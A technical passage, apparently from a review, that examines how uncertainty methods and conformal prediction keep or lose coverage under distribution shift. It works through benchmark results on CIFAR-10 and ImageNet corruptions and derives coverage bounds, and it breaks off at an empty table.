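Translation reduced coverage only slightly on CIFAR-10, from 99.2% to 98.1% for the ensemble and from 96.9% to 93.0% for the ordinary network. One likely reason is that Ovadia and colleagues had trained these networks on randomly cropped copies of the photographs, which moved each picture by up to four pixels. The networks had therefore already seen small translations. But Kompa and colleagues moved the pictures much further than that, so cropping is probably not the whole explanation.

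The corruptions were harder. This table gives coverage on clean images and average coverage over all 80 corrupted test sets, followed by the mean number of labels per prediction set for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 coverage, clean → corrupted | ImageNet coverage, clean → corrupted | ImageNet labels, clean → corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 99.2% → 91.1% | 97.0% → 92.3% | 13 → 105 |
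| Temperature scaling | 98.5% → 89.9% | 96.1% → 88.3% | 15 → 105 |
| Dropout | 98.7% → 88.6% | 96.1% → 85.8% | 13 → 88 |
| Variational inference | 97.6% → 88.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout, last layer only | 96.0% → 81.5% | 95.5% → 86.9% | 11 → 88 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 96.4% → 81.7% | 93.3% → 77.7% | 11 → 66 |
| Ordinary network | 96.4% → 82.3% | 95.3% → 85.3% | 11 → 81 |

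Every method returned more labels on corrupted images, but none returned enough to keep 95% coverage. On ImageNet, the fairest comparison is between the ensemble and temperature scaling, because both returned sets of 105 labels. The ensemble's coverage was four percentage points higher. Even so, sets this large would be too long for most people to use.

To compare methods whose sets differ in size, Kompa and colleagues fitted a line to coverage against set size at each severity, then counted how often each method lay above it. On ImageNet, ensembles were above the line most often at every severity, but the methods became more alike as the corruptions got stronger.

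Coverage also varied widely around these averages, depending on the corruption. If the reported standard errors treat the 80 test sets as the sample, the standard deviation across them was about 6 points for the ensemble and 11 for the ordinary network. In that case, the ordinary network's coverage must have fallen well below 80% on some corruptions.

### Sets that begin above 95%

Before any shift, most of these methods have coverage above 95%, by as much as five points on the digits. This is because the rule for building the sets adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability is at least 95%, and it often overshoots. For example, if a network gives its top three labels 80%, 14% and 4%, the rule needs all three and ends at 98%. Every set also includes at least the most probable label, so coverage can't be lower than accuracy. A network that classifies 99% of clean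 digits correctly has at least 99% coverage, whatever its probabilities are.

When a method's coverage is above nominal before a shift, comparing its later coverage with the nominal level understates the shift's effect. The ensemble's 91.1% coverage on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is 3.9 points below nominal, but 8.1 points below its coverage on clean images. Differences in coverage before the shift also complicate comparisons between methods. The ensemble's coverage is 8.8 points higher than the ordinary network's on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but it was already 2.8 points higher on clean ones.

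On ImageNet, clean coverage ranged from 93% to 97%, so the problem is smaller there. Under the shift, coverage fell by 4.7 points for the ensemble and 10.0 points for the ordinary network, which supports the claim that ensembles lose less coverage. A better-controlled test would set each method's threshold so that coverage is exactly 95% on clean images, as conformal prediction roughly does, and then apply the corruptions.

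### Regression intervals without label noise

Ensembles did badly in the regression part of Kompa and colleagues' study, where they measured the coverage of 95% intervals on nine tasks, such as predicting house prices, the strength of concrete and the output of a power plant. Average coverage was 63% for ensembles, 60% for dropout and 18% for dropout in the last layer. Variational inference and Gaussian processes reached 96%, and plain linear regression 94%.

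None of these tasks involved a shift. The ensemble's intervals failed because they reflect only how much its 40 networks disagree about the average answer, not how far individual answers scatter around it.

In the hospital example, suppose the networks' predictions for a patient have a standard deviation of half a day and are right on average. The interval then extends about one day either side of the prediction. If the stays of similar patients have a standard deviation of two days, the interval covers only 38% of those stays. Adding the two variances gives a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06 days, so the interval extends about four days either side and covers 96%.

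The results fit this explanation. In predicting protein structure, the ensemble's intervals had a width of 0.68 standard deviations of the answers and covered 41%, while those from variational inference had a width of 2.95 and covered 96%. Van der Lende and colleagues found that an ensemble's intervals were mostly too wide on what appears to be the same protein data. So the 63% reflects one way of turning an ensemble into intervals and is poor evidence against ensembles in general. An ensemble whose members each predict the scatter of the answers as well as their average would not have this fault.

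Coverage tests of regression models under shift are much rarer than tests of image classifiers. Besides the corrupted tables of van der Lende and colleagues, the main example is the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, which includes natural shifts.

### Spotting errors on shifted images

Results look much better when researchers test only whether a model is more uncertain about its wrong answers than its right ones. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) used AUROC to measure this for 19 methods, 18 of them on ImageNet with the same kind of pretrained network. As the ImageNet-C corruptions became more severe, accuracy fell below 25%, but AUROC stayed nearly constant for every method except one designed only to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

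On clean ImageNet, most methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the ordinary network's, so the choice of method made little difference for this purpose.

The result did not hold on CIFAR-10, where error detection got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may cover so many kinds of natural image that corrupted images are less strange to the network. That is plausible, but the experiments used different network designs for the two datasets, which could also explain the difference. For nine of their 13 tasks, the rankings of methods on the two datasets had a rank correlation of 0.5 or less.

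They also describe ECE on ImageNet as robust to corruption, which seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues. But they compare methods on this point only at the lowest severity, where Ovadia and colleagues also found small errors.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested a network that marks blood vessels in retinal photographs. The mild shift added noise and blur, and the strong shift added more of both and lowered the resolution. The Dice score for overlap with the correct outline fell from 0.764 on clean images to 0.517 under the mild shift and 0.186 under the strong one. The AUROC for detecting wrong pixels fell from 0.765 to 0.648 and 0.655, respectively.

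Maganti reports that AUROC fell by 14%, compared with 75% for Dice, but AUROC's advantage over chance (0.5) fell by 42%, from 0.265 to 0.155. The shifts also reduced the benefit of having Maganti's system hand the most uncertain pixels in each image to a person. This lowered the error rate among the remaining pixels by 45.6% on clean images, but by only 7.9% under the mild shift and 25.0% under the strong one. AUROC was almost the same under both shifts, so it is a poor guide on its own to how much work such a system will save. It averages over all pairs of pixels, while the system depends mostly on the most uncertain ones.

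The test set had only 20 images, and Maganti tried only one network design. In five-fold cross-validation on the clean training images, AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.83, slightly more than it dropped under shift.

### How ranking survives while coverage collapses

AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones and, unlike coverage, doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Suppose a classifier is either confident or unsure about each of 1,000 images. On both clean and shifted images, it is confident in 90% of the cases it gets right and unsure in 70% of those it gets wrong. The shift lowers accuracy from 90% to 25%.

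| Images | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 810 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Shifted | 225 | 225 | 25 | 525 |

A randomly chosen wrong answer is less certain than a randomly chosen right one with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%. They tie in another 34% of pairs, and ties count half, so AUROC is 0.80 both before and after the shift. But the share of confident answers that are right falls from 96% on clean images to 50% on shifted ones.

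Suppose the classifier returns one label when it is confident and a long list when it is unsure, and the list always contains the true label. Coverage on clean images is then (810 + 90 + 70)/1,000 = 97%. On shifted images, it is (225 + 25 + 525)/1,000 = 77.5%. In practice, the long lists would probably miss some true labels, which would lower coverage further.

As with fever in the flu example, confidence is as common within each group as before, but it predicts something different because the group sizes have changed.

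Regression intervals can fail in the same way. A shift that triples every error has the same effect on coverage as cutting every interval to a third of its length. The ranking of predictions by error does not change, but if the errors are normally distributed, coverage falls from 90% to 42%.

A confidence ranking that still holds under shift is useful for deciding which cases a person should check first, but it isn't enough to decide which cases can go unchecked. A hospital that accepted every confident answer in the table would accept 450 on shifted images, and half of those would be wrong.

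In Maganti's experiment, temperature scaling rescaled all probabilities by the same rule, which kept their order. AUROC for dropout therefore stayed at 0.722, although ECE rose from 3.5 to 4.3 points. A test that reports only AUROC would miss any shift that makes a model more overconfident without changing how it ranks cases.

The level of uncertainty can also rise too little when accuracy falls. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) tested networks that find objects in photographs on images ranging from bad-weather scenes to cartoons and tattoos. Accuracy dropped sharply, but entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, rose only slightly. This happened with both dropout and their own method, which randomly skips whole blocks of layers. If prediction sets grew as little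 as the entropy did, they would lose coverage quickly.

### Do the older results hold for newer models?

Most work since 2025 still measures probability calibration rather than coverage. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older image classifiers with newer ones pretrained at much larger scale. On ImageNet-C, ECE rose for the older models, as Ovadia and colleagues had found, but for the newer models it was lower than on clean images.

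Part of the newer designs' improvement in calibration may come from underconfidence. ConvNeXt, one of these designs, remained underconfident even under severe shifts. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions with 70% confidence and is right 85% of the time on clean data. After a shift, it is 60% confident and right 62% of the time. ECE has fallen from 15 points to 2 because accuracy fell more than confidence, which was already too low.

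Correcting the model's confidence on clean data removes this protection. Temperature scaling that raises 70% to 85% also raises 60% to about 70%, so the corrected model would have an ECE of zero on clean data and 8 points after the shift. Conformal prediction has a similar effect because it sets its threshold on clean data, which removes most of the margin left by underconfidence. A low ECE under corruption is therefore no evidence that an underconfident model's conformal sets would keep their coverage.

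Temperature scaling has also proved weak in newer models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large models pretrained on images of the Earth's surface by adding clouds to the images. For one model, ECE under cloud was 40.0 points without temperature scaling and 40.3 with it. Ensembles of small classifiers on top of the pretrained model helped somewhat but left large errors. Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud and kept accuracy about the same.

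Ensembles still generally do well. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), an ensemble of three vision transformers, a newer network design, was 82.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 80.7% for one network. It also had the best Brier score and log-likelihood. But accuracy this high suggests that the test images were clean, so the result doesn't establish how ensembles of vision transformers behave under shift.

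In Maganti's tests on clean retinal images, an ensemble of five networks had the lowest ECE, at 3.1 points. Comparing a single network's outputs on flipped and rotated copies of each image was better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.881 against the ensemble's 0.833, and took less than a quarter of the time.

The case for dropout has weakened. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that dropout lowers ECE but hurts performance on out-of-distribution data. In the 2019 results, dropout already had a slightly worse median Brier score than the ordinary network on corrupted ImageNet images (0.754 versus 0.733), despite a much better ECE.

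The 2025 paper also compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. Adding dropout or an ensemble lowered ECE in both cases, but ECE remained about twice as high with ordinary training. The training method can therefore matter as much as the uncertainty method added afterwards. The older studies could not have detected this because they compared uncertainty methods on a few fixed designs.

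The ranking of methods also depends on the measure used. *TrustMix* (2026) tests its new calibration method on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with an older convolutional network and a vision transformer. The method has the lowest or tied-for-lowest ECE, but other methods sometimes have a better log-likelihood.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calibrates on clean ImageNet photographs and tests coverage under Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog at all five severities. Ordinary split conformal prediction loses coverage under all three corruptions. Versions that allow for a fixed amount of shift keep higher coverage, but they also get worse as severity rises.

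These tests confirm that coverage still fails on corrupted images, but they compare ways of setting the conformal threshold. They don't compare ensembles with dropout or temperature scaling. Newer evidence on ensembles and temperature scaling broadly matches the 2019 ranking for probability calibration. Few studies have compared the coverage of these methods on large pretrained models, so it is unclear whether ensembles would keep their four-point lead over temperature scaling on those models.

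## Working out how much coverage a shift can cost

A conformal prediction set or interval contains the true answer exactly when that answer's score is at most the threshold q. A tester who knows how far a shift can move the scores can therefore calculate the largest possible loss of coverage. If the measured loss is larger, either the test contains a mistake or the tester was wrong about the shift.

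### The distance between old and new scores

Let F_P(q) be the share of clean cases that score at most q, and F_Q(q) the share of shifted cases that do. These shares are the coverage before and after the shift, so coverage falls by F_P(q) − F_Q(q).

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

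Coverage is the probability of one such event, that the score is at most q, so it can't fall by more than the TV between the old and new score distributions. This holds for every threshold q, and therefore on average over calibration sets, so coverage after the shift is at least 1 − α − TV. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof.

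For the hospital, suppose the errors in each age group follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Coverage within three days is 95% for younger patients and 70% for older ones, which implies standard deviations of about 1.5 and 2.9 days. When the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, the TV between the old and new scores is 0.09, so coverage can't fall below 81%. It falls to 82.5%. The bound is close because the gap in coverage between the two groups would be widest at a threshold of about two days, not far from the three used here. If a shift only turned errors of half a day into errors of one day, the TV could be large but coverage wouldn't change.

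### Why the distance between inputs is no help

The TV between the scores is never larger than the TV between the data they come from, so the TV between the data also gives a valid bound, though usually a very loose one. At the hospital, the TV between the old and new age mixes is 0.3, which guarantees only 60% coverage. Simple arithmetic gives a tighter bound. If overall coverage was 90% and four in five patients were under 65, coverage among older patients was at least 50%, so coverage in an equal mix is at least 75%.

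The bound becomes useless with images. TV equals 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible detector at telling clean cases from altered ones when the two are equally common. In MNIST's images of handwritten digits, most background pixels are exactly black. Adding Gaussian noise, even noise far too weak to see, leaves hardly any pixel exactly black, so a detector can be right every time. TV is then 1, and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero even though the model's predictions may barely have changed.

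Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that a score reduces each case to one number, which usually makes the distributions much harder to tell apart. This is especially true if the shift affects features that the model ignores.

### When the calibration cases differ from one another

The simple bound treats all calibration cases as draws from one distribution. Barber and colleagues give each case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and prove that

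coverage gap ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ TV(R, Rⁱ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

R is the list of all the scores, including the new case's, and Rⁱ is the same list after calibration case i and the new case swap places. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the coverage bound for any joint distribution, so the cases may depend on each other. If they are independent, TV(R, Rⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the TV between the score distributions of case i and the new case.

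In an ordinary synthetic test, all the calibration cases are clean and every dᵢ has the same value d. The weighted bound is then close to 2d, about twice the simple one, so the tester should use the simple one. The weighted bound is meant for calibration sets that mix cases from before and after the shift. Suppose the hospital calibrates on 300 patients from before the clinic closed and 200 from after, with d = 0.09 for the earlier patients. With equal weights, the gap is at most 300 × 0.172/501, or 10.3 points. If the earlier patients each get a weight of 0.1, it is at most 30 × 0.172/231, or 2.2 points.

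The tester has to choose the weights without looking at the data. Setting them all to zero would make the bound zero, but the interval would be infinitely long.

For a gradual drift, a rough idea of its speed is enough to bound the coverage gap. If each step back in time adds at most 0.0001 to the distance, and each case has 99% of the weight of the next one, the gap is at most 2 × 0.0001/0.01 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

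Barber and colleagues also predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time. Their unweighted 90% intervals had 85.2% coverage. When they shuffled the same records into random order, coverage was 89.9%, so the loss came from changes over time. The bound couldn't have predicted the size of this loss, because nobody knows the distances in it. It also couldn't have predicted whether coverage would rise or fall, because a matching theorem allows coverage to rise by about as much as it can fall.

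### Small changes to every case and large changes to a few

TV is a poor measure of small movements in the scores. If all scores are whole numbers and a shift adds 0.2 to each, the TV is 1. TV overstates the effect on coverage even when scores are smoothly distributed. Suppose a model's errors follow a standard normal distribution, the score is the absolute error, and the threshold is 1.645. Adding 0.2 to every score lowers coverage by 4.8 percentage points, but the TV is 0.16.

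Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, treat small and large movements separately. Their shifts move every score by at most ε, then replace up to a fraction ρ of the scores with any values. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance in the title combines these two kinds of change. When ε = 0, these are the shifts with a TV of at most ρ.

The lowest possible coverage follows in three steps:

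1. A case with an old score of at most q − ε stays covered unless its score is one of those replaced.
2. The share of cases with such scores is F(q − ε), where F is the clean distribution, and the shift replaces at most a fraction ρ of all scores. Coverage is therefore at least F(q − ε) − ρ.
3. No higher guarantee is possible. The worst shift raises every score by ε and then moves a fraction ρ of the scores from below the threshold to above it.

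To guarantee coverage of 1 − α, the tester sets F(q − ε) − ρ equal to 1 − α and solves for the threshold:

q = F⁻¹(1 − α + ρ) + ε.

This table applies both formulas to the standard normal errors, with α = 0.1.

| ε | ρ | Lowest coverage with half-width 1.645 | Half-width that guarantees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 1.645 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 85.2% | 1.845 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 85.0% | 1.960 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 80.2% | 2.160 |
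| 0.2 | 0.09 | 76.2% | 2.776 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 75.2% | None |

With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05, the threshold is 2.16, which is the 95% quantile of the absolute errors (1.96) plus 0.2. The interval is 31% longer than before, and if no shift occurs, it covers 96.9% of cases. When ρ reaches α, no finite interval can guarantee 90% coverage, because the replaced scores alone could account for all of the 10% of misses allowed.

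With a finite calibration set, Aolaritei and colleagues replace α with β = α + (α − ρ − 2)/n. For n = 500, ρ = 0.05 and a 90% coverage target, the threshold is the 477th smallest score plus ε, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses the 451st smallest score. The correction is slightly conservative. By their theorem, the 476th score would be enough, since 476/501 − 0.05 is just over 90%.

### Noise experiments on MNIST and ImageNet

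Aolaritei and colleagues tested the corrected threshold on digits and photographs. They added random noise between −u and u to every channel of every pixel, and replaced a fraction p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. The three settings, from mildest to strongest, were u = 0.25 with p = 1%, u = 0.5 with p = 2.5%, and u = 1 with p = 5%. They calibrated on clean images and used 30 random splits for each setting.

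The deliberately false labels, which imitate errors in real labels, correspond to the fraction ρ, and the noise corresponds to ε. The score was the negative logarithm of the label's probability, so ε = 2 allows the true label's probability to fall to about a seventh of its former value.

Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage at each step. The corrected threshold kept coverage at 90% or higher in every setting, as did an older method that measures distance with the χ² divergence instead. The two methods returned sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the χ² sets were much larger on MNIST. This comparison is rough because the group tuned the χ² method separately for each setting and had trouble finding the smallest radius that worked.

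In theory, ε should be u times the steepest rate at which the score can change anywhere. The group found this far too loose and set ε = 2u instead, because a factor of 2 was enough to keep coverage. So the experiment confirms that a modest correction can work, but not that testers can calculate its size in advance from the theory. For a new kind of noise, a tester would need labelled shifted data to find the factor again.

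They had the same difficulty with iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs whose test images come from new camera positions. Many combinations of ε and ρ brought coverage up to 90%, the best of them with prediction sets of about seven labels out of 182. But they found these combinations by measuring coverage on the labelled test images, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

In a synthetic test, each altered case has a clean copy, so the tester can choose any ε and measure ρ, the share of cases whose score rises by more than ε. Suppose the score rises by more than 0.5 in 6% of photographs, and 84% of the clean copies have a score of at most q − 0.5. Then at least 78% of the altered copies are covered. The tester can measure coverage directly on the same photographs, so ε and ρ are mainly useful for finding out whether a loss came from a small change to every case or a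 large change to a few.

### Bounds from unlabelled data

The scores so far are computed from the true answers, so the tester needs labels. A new hospital may have thousands of scans but no labels for them. Correia and Louizos derive a bound for this situation on the average coverage gap over all values of α from 0 to 1.

As α runs from 0 to 1, each clean calibration score is the threshold for an equal share of the values. The average gap is therefore at most

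∫ p(s) |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)| ds,

where p is the density of the clean scores. Replacing p(s) by its highest value gives a simpler but looser bound, the peak density times the area between the curves F_P and F_Q. That area is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

F_Q still depends on the unknown true labels. But a classifier scores every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. This gives upper and lower limits for F_Q, which bound the average gap.

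With many possible labels, these limits are far apart. A set that contains the highest-scoring label must contain every label, so without the true labels, the tester only knows that coverage is at least the share of sets that contain every label and at most the share that are not empty. The upper limit can still be useful. In the contrast test described earlier, 76% of the sets were empty, so coverage couldn't be above 24%.

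Correia and Louizos also try a narrower range. For the low end, they draw a random label according to the model's own probabilities, as if these were correct. For the high end, they draw a label completely at random, as if the model's predictions were unrelated to the true label. The true scores usually fall between the two, but this is not guaranteed, because a model that is confidently wrong can do worse than one whose predictions are uninformative.

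An average over all α can also overstate or understate the loss for a user who needs 90% coverage. Adding 0.2 to every score in the normal example causes an average gap of 10.6 points, and the bound with the peak density is 16, but the gap at 90% is only 4.8. Understating the loss is more dangerous, and it can happen when a shift raises the scores ranked between the 70th and 90th percentiles to just above the threshold. Coverage then falls from 90% to 70%, yet the average gap is only two points. Correia and Louizos derive a version of the bound for a single α, but describe it as loose and of limited practical use.

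Sampling error loosens the bounds further. With 300 clean and 300 shifted cases, the allowance for sampling error at 90% confidence is 16 points. Reducing it to two points takes about 18,400 cases of each kind.

Correia and Louizos mainly use the bound to choose weights for the calibration cases, but they also test ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target. Its coverage on ImageNet-C was 78.7% at severity 1, 58.7% at severity 3 and 29.8% at severity 5. Kompa and colleagues found a much smaller loss of coverage on the same corruptions, probably because their sets grow when the model becomes unsure. Correia and Louizos include every label above a fixed probability, and their sets grew only from 2.7 labels to 3.3. Covering 90% of the images at severity 5 with the same scores would have taken sets of 339 labels on average.

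### A bound from the model's own predictions

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* studies another way to do without labels. In pseudo-calibration, the tester calibrates on shifted inputs and treats the model's top prediction for each as its true label. The bound on coverage has a simple derivation:

1. The predictions for the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so the set contains the predicted label at least 1 − α of the time.
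2. If the set contains the predicted label but not the true one, the prediction was wrong. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α minus the model's error rate on the shifted data.
3. That error rate is unknown, but it is at most the average ramp loss on clean data plus L × D.

The ramp loss depends on the margin, the true label's logit minus the largest other logit. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to 1, and stays at 0 for larger margins. L is the most the margin can change per unit of distance, and D is the average distance between clean and shifted inputs of the same class.

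Distances between images have little to do with how the classifier represents them, so the experiments estimate L and D from the latent features h, the representation just before the last layer. D is the mean distance between the features of clean and shifted copies, leaving out the largest 10%. L is the largest distance between the last-layer weight vectors w of any two labels. The difference between the logits of labels j and k is (wⱼ − wₖ) · h plus a constant, so moving h by a distance D changes it by at most ‖wⱼ − wₖ‖ × D. Leaving out the largest distances can make D too small, so the resulting curve is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee.

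The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of the movement. In the earlier example with 512 coordinates, noise of length 2.3 changed the logit by only about 0.1. With L = 1, the bound would allow for a change of 2.3, which is too large for it to guarantee anything.

The experiments randomly changed the contrast, brightness and position of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and added Gaussian noise. The nominal coverage was 80%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the bounds were low but fell with coverage as the shift grew.

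On CIFAR-100 with a mild shift, measured coverage was 41.8%, but the bound was only 16.7%, even with the ramp loss measured on labelled shifted images. Much of the difference arises because the bound treats every wrong prediction as ending up in the set, when only 72% of them did. The rest comes from the ramp loss, which was 63% compared with an error rate of 54% because it also penalises correct predictions with a small margin.

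Pseudo-calibration itself had mixed results. At a medium shift on MNIST, it gave 51% coverage, compared with 37% after calibration on clean images. At the mild shift on CIFAR-100, it gave 42%, compared with 75% after calibration on clean images. Its CIFAR-100 sets never contained more than one label, so coverage couldn't exceed the classifier's accuracy of 46%. A modified version that sometimes uses random labels reached 93% coverage, but with sets of 15 labels, whereas calibration on labelled shifted images reached 80% with about six.

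### Choosing a bound

| Bound | What the tester needs | Labels for the shifted data? | When it is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV between scores | The distance between clean and shifted scores | Yes | Scores change far from the threshold, or all move slightly |
| Weighted TV | A distance for each calibration case | Yes, or a judgement made in advance | All calibration cases come from one distribution |
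| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε and ρ | Yes, but altered copies keep their original labels | Few scores lie just below the threshold, or ε comes from the steepest possible change |
| Transport without labels | The scores of all labels on shifted inputs | No | There are many labels, or only one value of α matters |
| Pseudo-calibration | The clean ramp loss, L and D | No, if each shifted input has a clean copy | The classifier is inaccurate, or the features move in harmless directions |

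Real data from a new hospital have no clean copies. If they also lack labels, nobody can measure the distance between old and new inputs of the same class, so D has to be assumed. The transport bound avoids this problem but gives a very wide range.

### When measured coverage falls below a bound

If measured coverage falls below the bound, a tester should first rule out chance. Suppose the tester assumes ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05 in the normal example, so coverage should be at least 80.2%, but measures 76% on 1,000 cases. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so the result is more than three standard errors below the bound. If the bound starts from the nominal 90%, the tester also has to allow for a calibration set that gives less than 90% coverage by chance, or instead compare the bound with the measured drop in coverage from clean to altered copies.

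The next thing to check is the code. If the tester measured ε and ρ on the same cases as coverage, the bound follows from arithmetic and holds under any shift. Coverage below the bound must then come from a mistake, such as using a different threshold for the altered copies or putting the labels in the wrong order.

If the tester assumed the values of ε and ρ, the shift was probably larger than expected. The tester can check this by comparing the scores of clean and altered copies to see whether more than 5% of the scores rose by over 0.2. For pseudo-calibration, the cause may be a value of D that left out the largest movements, or a change in how common the classes are, which the theorem excludes.

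A bound can also show that a shift was not of the assumed kind. Even without knowing the coverage in either age group, the hospital staff can tell that a change to an equal age mix won't lower coverage below 75%. If coverage were 65% among enough new patients to rule out chance, the staff could conclude that something besides the age mix had changed.

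## Testing methods designed for shift or tuned on it

Researchers have designed many uncertainty methods specifically for distribution shift. Some assume a certain kind of shift and correct for it. Others tune a threshold or temperature on deliberately altered data. These methods are hard to test fairly because they tend to look robust under the shift their developers designed or tuned them for.

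When a method is tuned on exactly the shift used to test it, the result is known in advance. Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise to 500 calibration photographs, uses them to set a conformal threshold for 90% coverage, and measures coverage on test photographs with the same noise. The calibration and test photographs are exchangeable, so average coverage will be about 90% for any model. This confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show whether coverage would hold under a different shift, such as fog.

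### Reweighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction for covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration case gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common its input is in the new data than in the old. For a new input x, the threshold q̂ is the smallest value that satisfies

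Σᵢ w(xᵢ) 1[sᵢ ≤ q̂] / (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α,

where 1[sᵢ ≤ q̂] is 1 if the score sᵢ is at most q̂ and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary rule. The ordinary proof pools the calibration cases with the new case and treats each as equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its weight.

At the hospital, the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%, so each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With the normal errors assumed earlier, the interval widens from three days either side to about 3.8. Overall coverage returns to 90% but is still uneven, at about 99% for younger patients and 81% for older ones.

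Unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ². For 400 younger and 100 older patients, it is 500²/781, or 320. If 95% of new patients were older, it would be about 111, and the standard deviation of true coverage between calibration sets would rise from 1.3 points to almost 3. Under a very strong shift, a single new case can have more than 10% of the total weight, and the method must then return an infinite interval.

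The method also needs the weights, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires either knowing both distributions or having a separate sample of new inputs to estimate their ratio. A tester who made the shift by exponential tilting knows the weights exactly. Giving them to the method tests the formula but not the estimation, which is probably the harder part in practice, so the tester should also run the method with estimated weights.

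For corrupted images, the ratio may be useless even in principle. If a detector can always tell clean photographs from noisy ones, none of the clean calibration images could have come from the noisy distribution, so their true weights are all zero. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods that use estimated weights to choose a temperature. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, expected calibration error (ECE) was 22.3 points without correction, but 38.8 and 52.2 with the weighted methods.

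### Unknown mixtures of groups

Wang and colleagues address shifts that change the proportions of known groups, which they call domains. They train a classifier to estimate which domain each new input belongs to. One version of their method averages these estimates over the unlabelled test set, giving a share λₖ for each domain k. If domain k has nₖ calibration cases, of which mₖ(q̂) score at most q̂, the threshold is the smallest q̂ for which

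Σₖ λₖ mₖ(q̂)/(nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantees coverage if the estimated shares are correct on average in every possible test mixture. A second version uses the estimates for each input separately and needs a more accurate domain classifier.

One paper tested its method on ImageNet, with 26 domains of three classes each and a nominal coverage of 95%. Each of the 100 test environments mixed the domains in shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. These mixtures are very uneven, on average about as concentrated as an equal mix of three domains. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below 95% coverage in some environments, while both versions of the new method kept their coverage in all of them. Using the hardest domain's threshold everywhere also kept coverage, but the prediction sets were much too large.

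The test closely matches the method, because every environment mixes the same 26 domains that the domain classifier was trained to recognise. The domains are also groups of classes, so changing their shares is a label shift. A harder test would leave one domain out of both the calibration set and the domain classifier's training data, then include it in the test mixtures. The classifier would have to assign the new images to the domains it was trained on, and coverage would depend on whether those domains are as difficult as the omitted one.

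Wang and colleagues also tested a third version that doesn't use domain labels. For each test image, it keeps the 10% of calibration images with the most similar representations and gives the closest ones the most weight. Coverage reached 95% in most environments but varied more than with the first two versions.

The domain method is stricter than ordinary conformal prediction even without a shift. Half of the ImageNet validation images in three classes is about 75, so nₖ + 1 is 76. With equal shares, the rule requires about 96.3% of the calibration scores to be below the threshold, while ordinary conformal prediction on all 1,950 images requires barely more than 95%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives some excess coverage, which matters most when the shift is mild.

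### Widening sets when the model is unsure

Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, use the model's own uncertainty on the new data. Their method works as follows:

1. Set an ordinary conformal threshold τ on clean data, so that a prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least τ.
2. Run the model on the unlabelled new data and compute the entropy of each prediction.
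3. Find the value u that 90% of these entropies don't exceed (for a 90% coverage target).
4. If u is greater than 1, lower the threshold to τ/u, or to τ/u² for a stronger correction.

With τ = 0.2 and u = 2, the threshold falls to 0.1 or 0.05. But if entropy is computed with natural logarithms, it can't exceed 0.69 for a model with two labels, so the correction would never apply, however severe the shift.

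A second version also updates the network on the new data to reduce its entropy. The table gives coverage with the stronger correction on five natural shifts, followed by the mean number of labels per set.

| Test data | Ordinary threshold | Corrected threshold | Corrected threshold, updated network |
|---|---|---|---|
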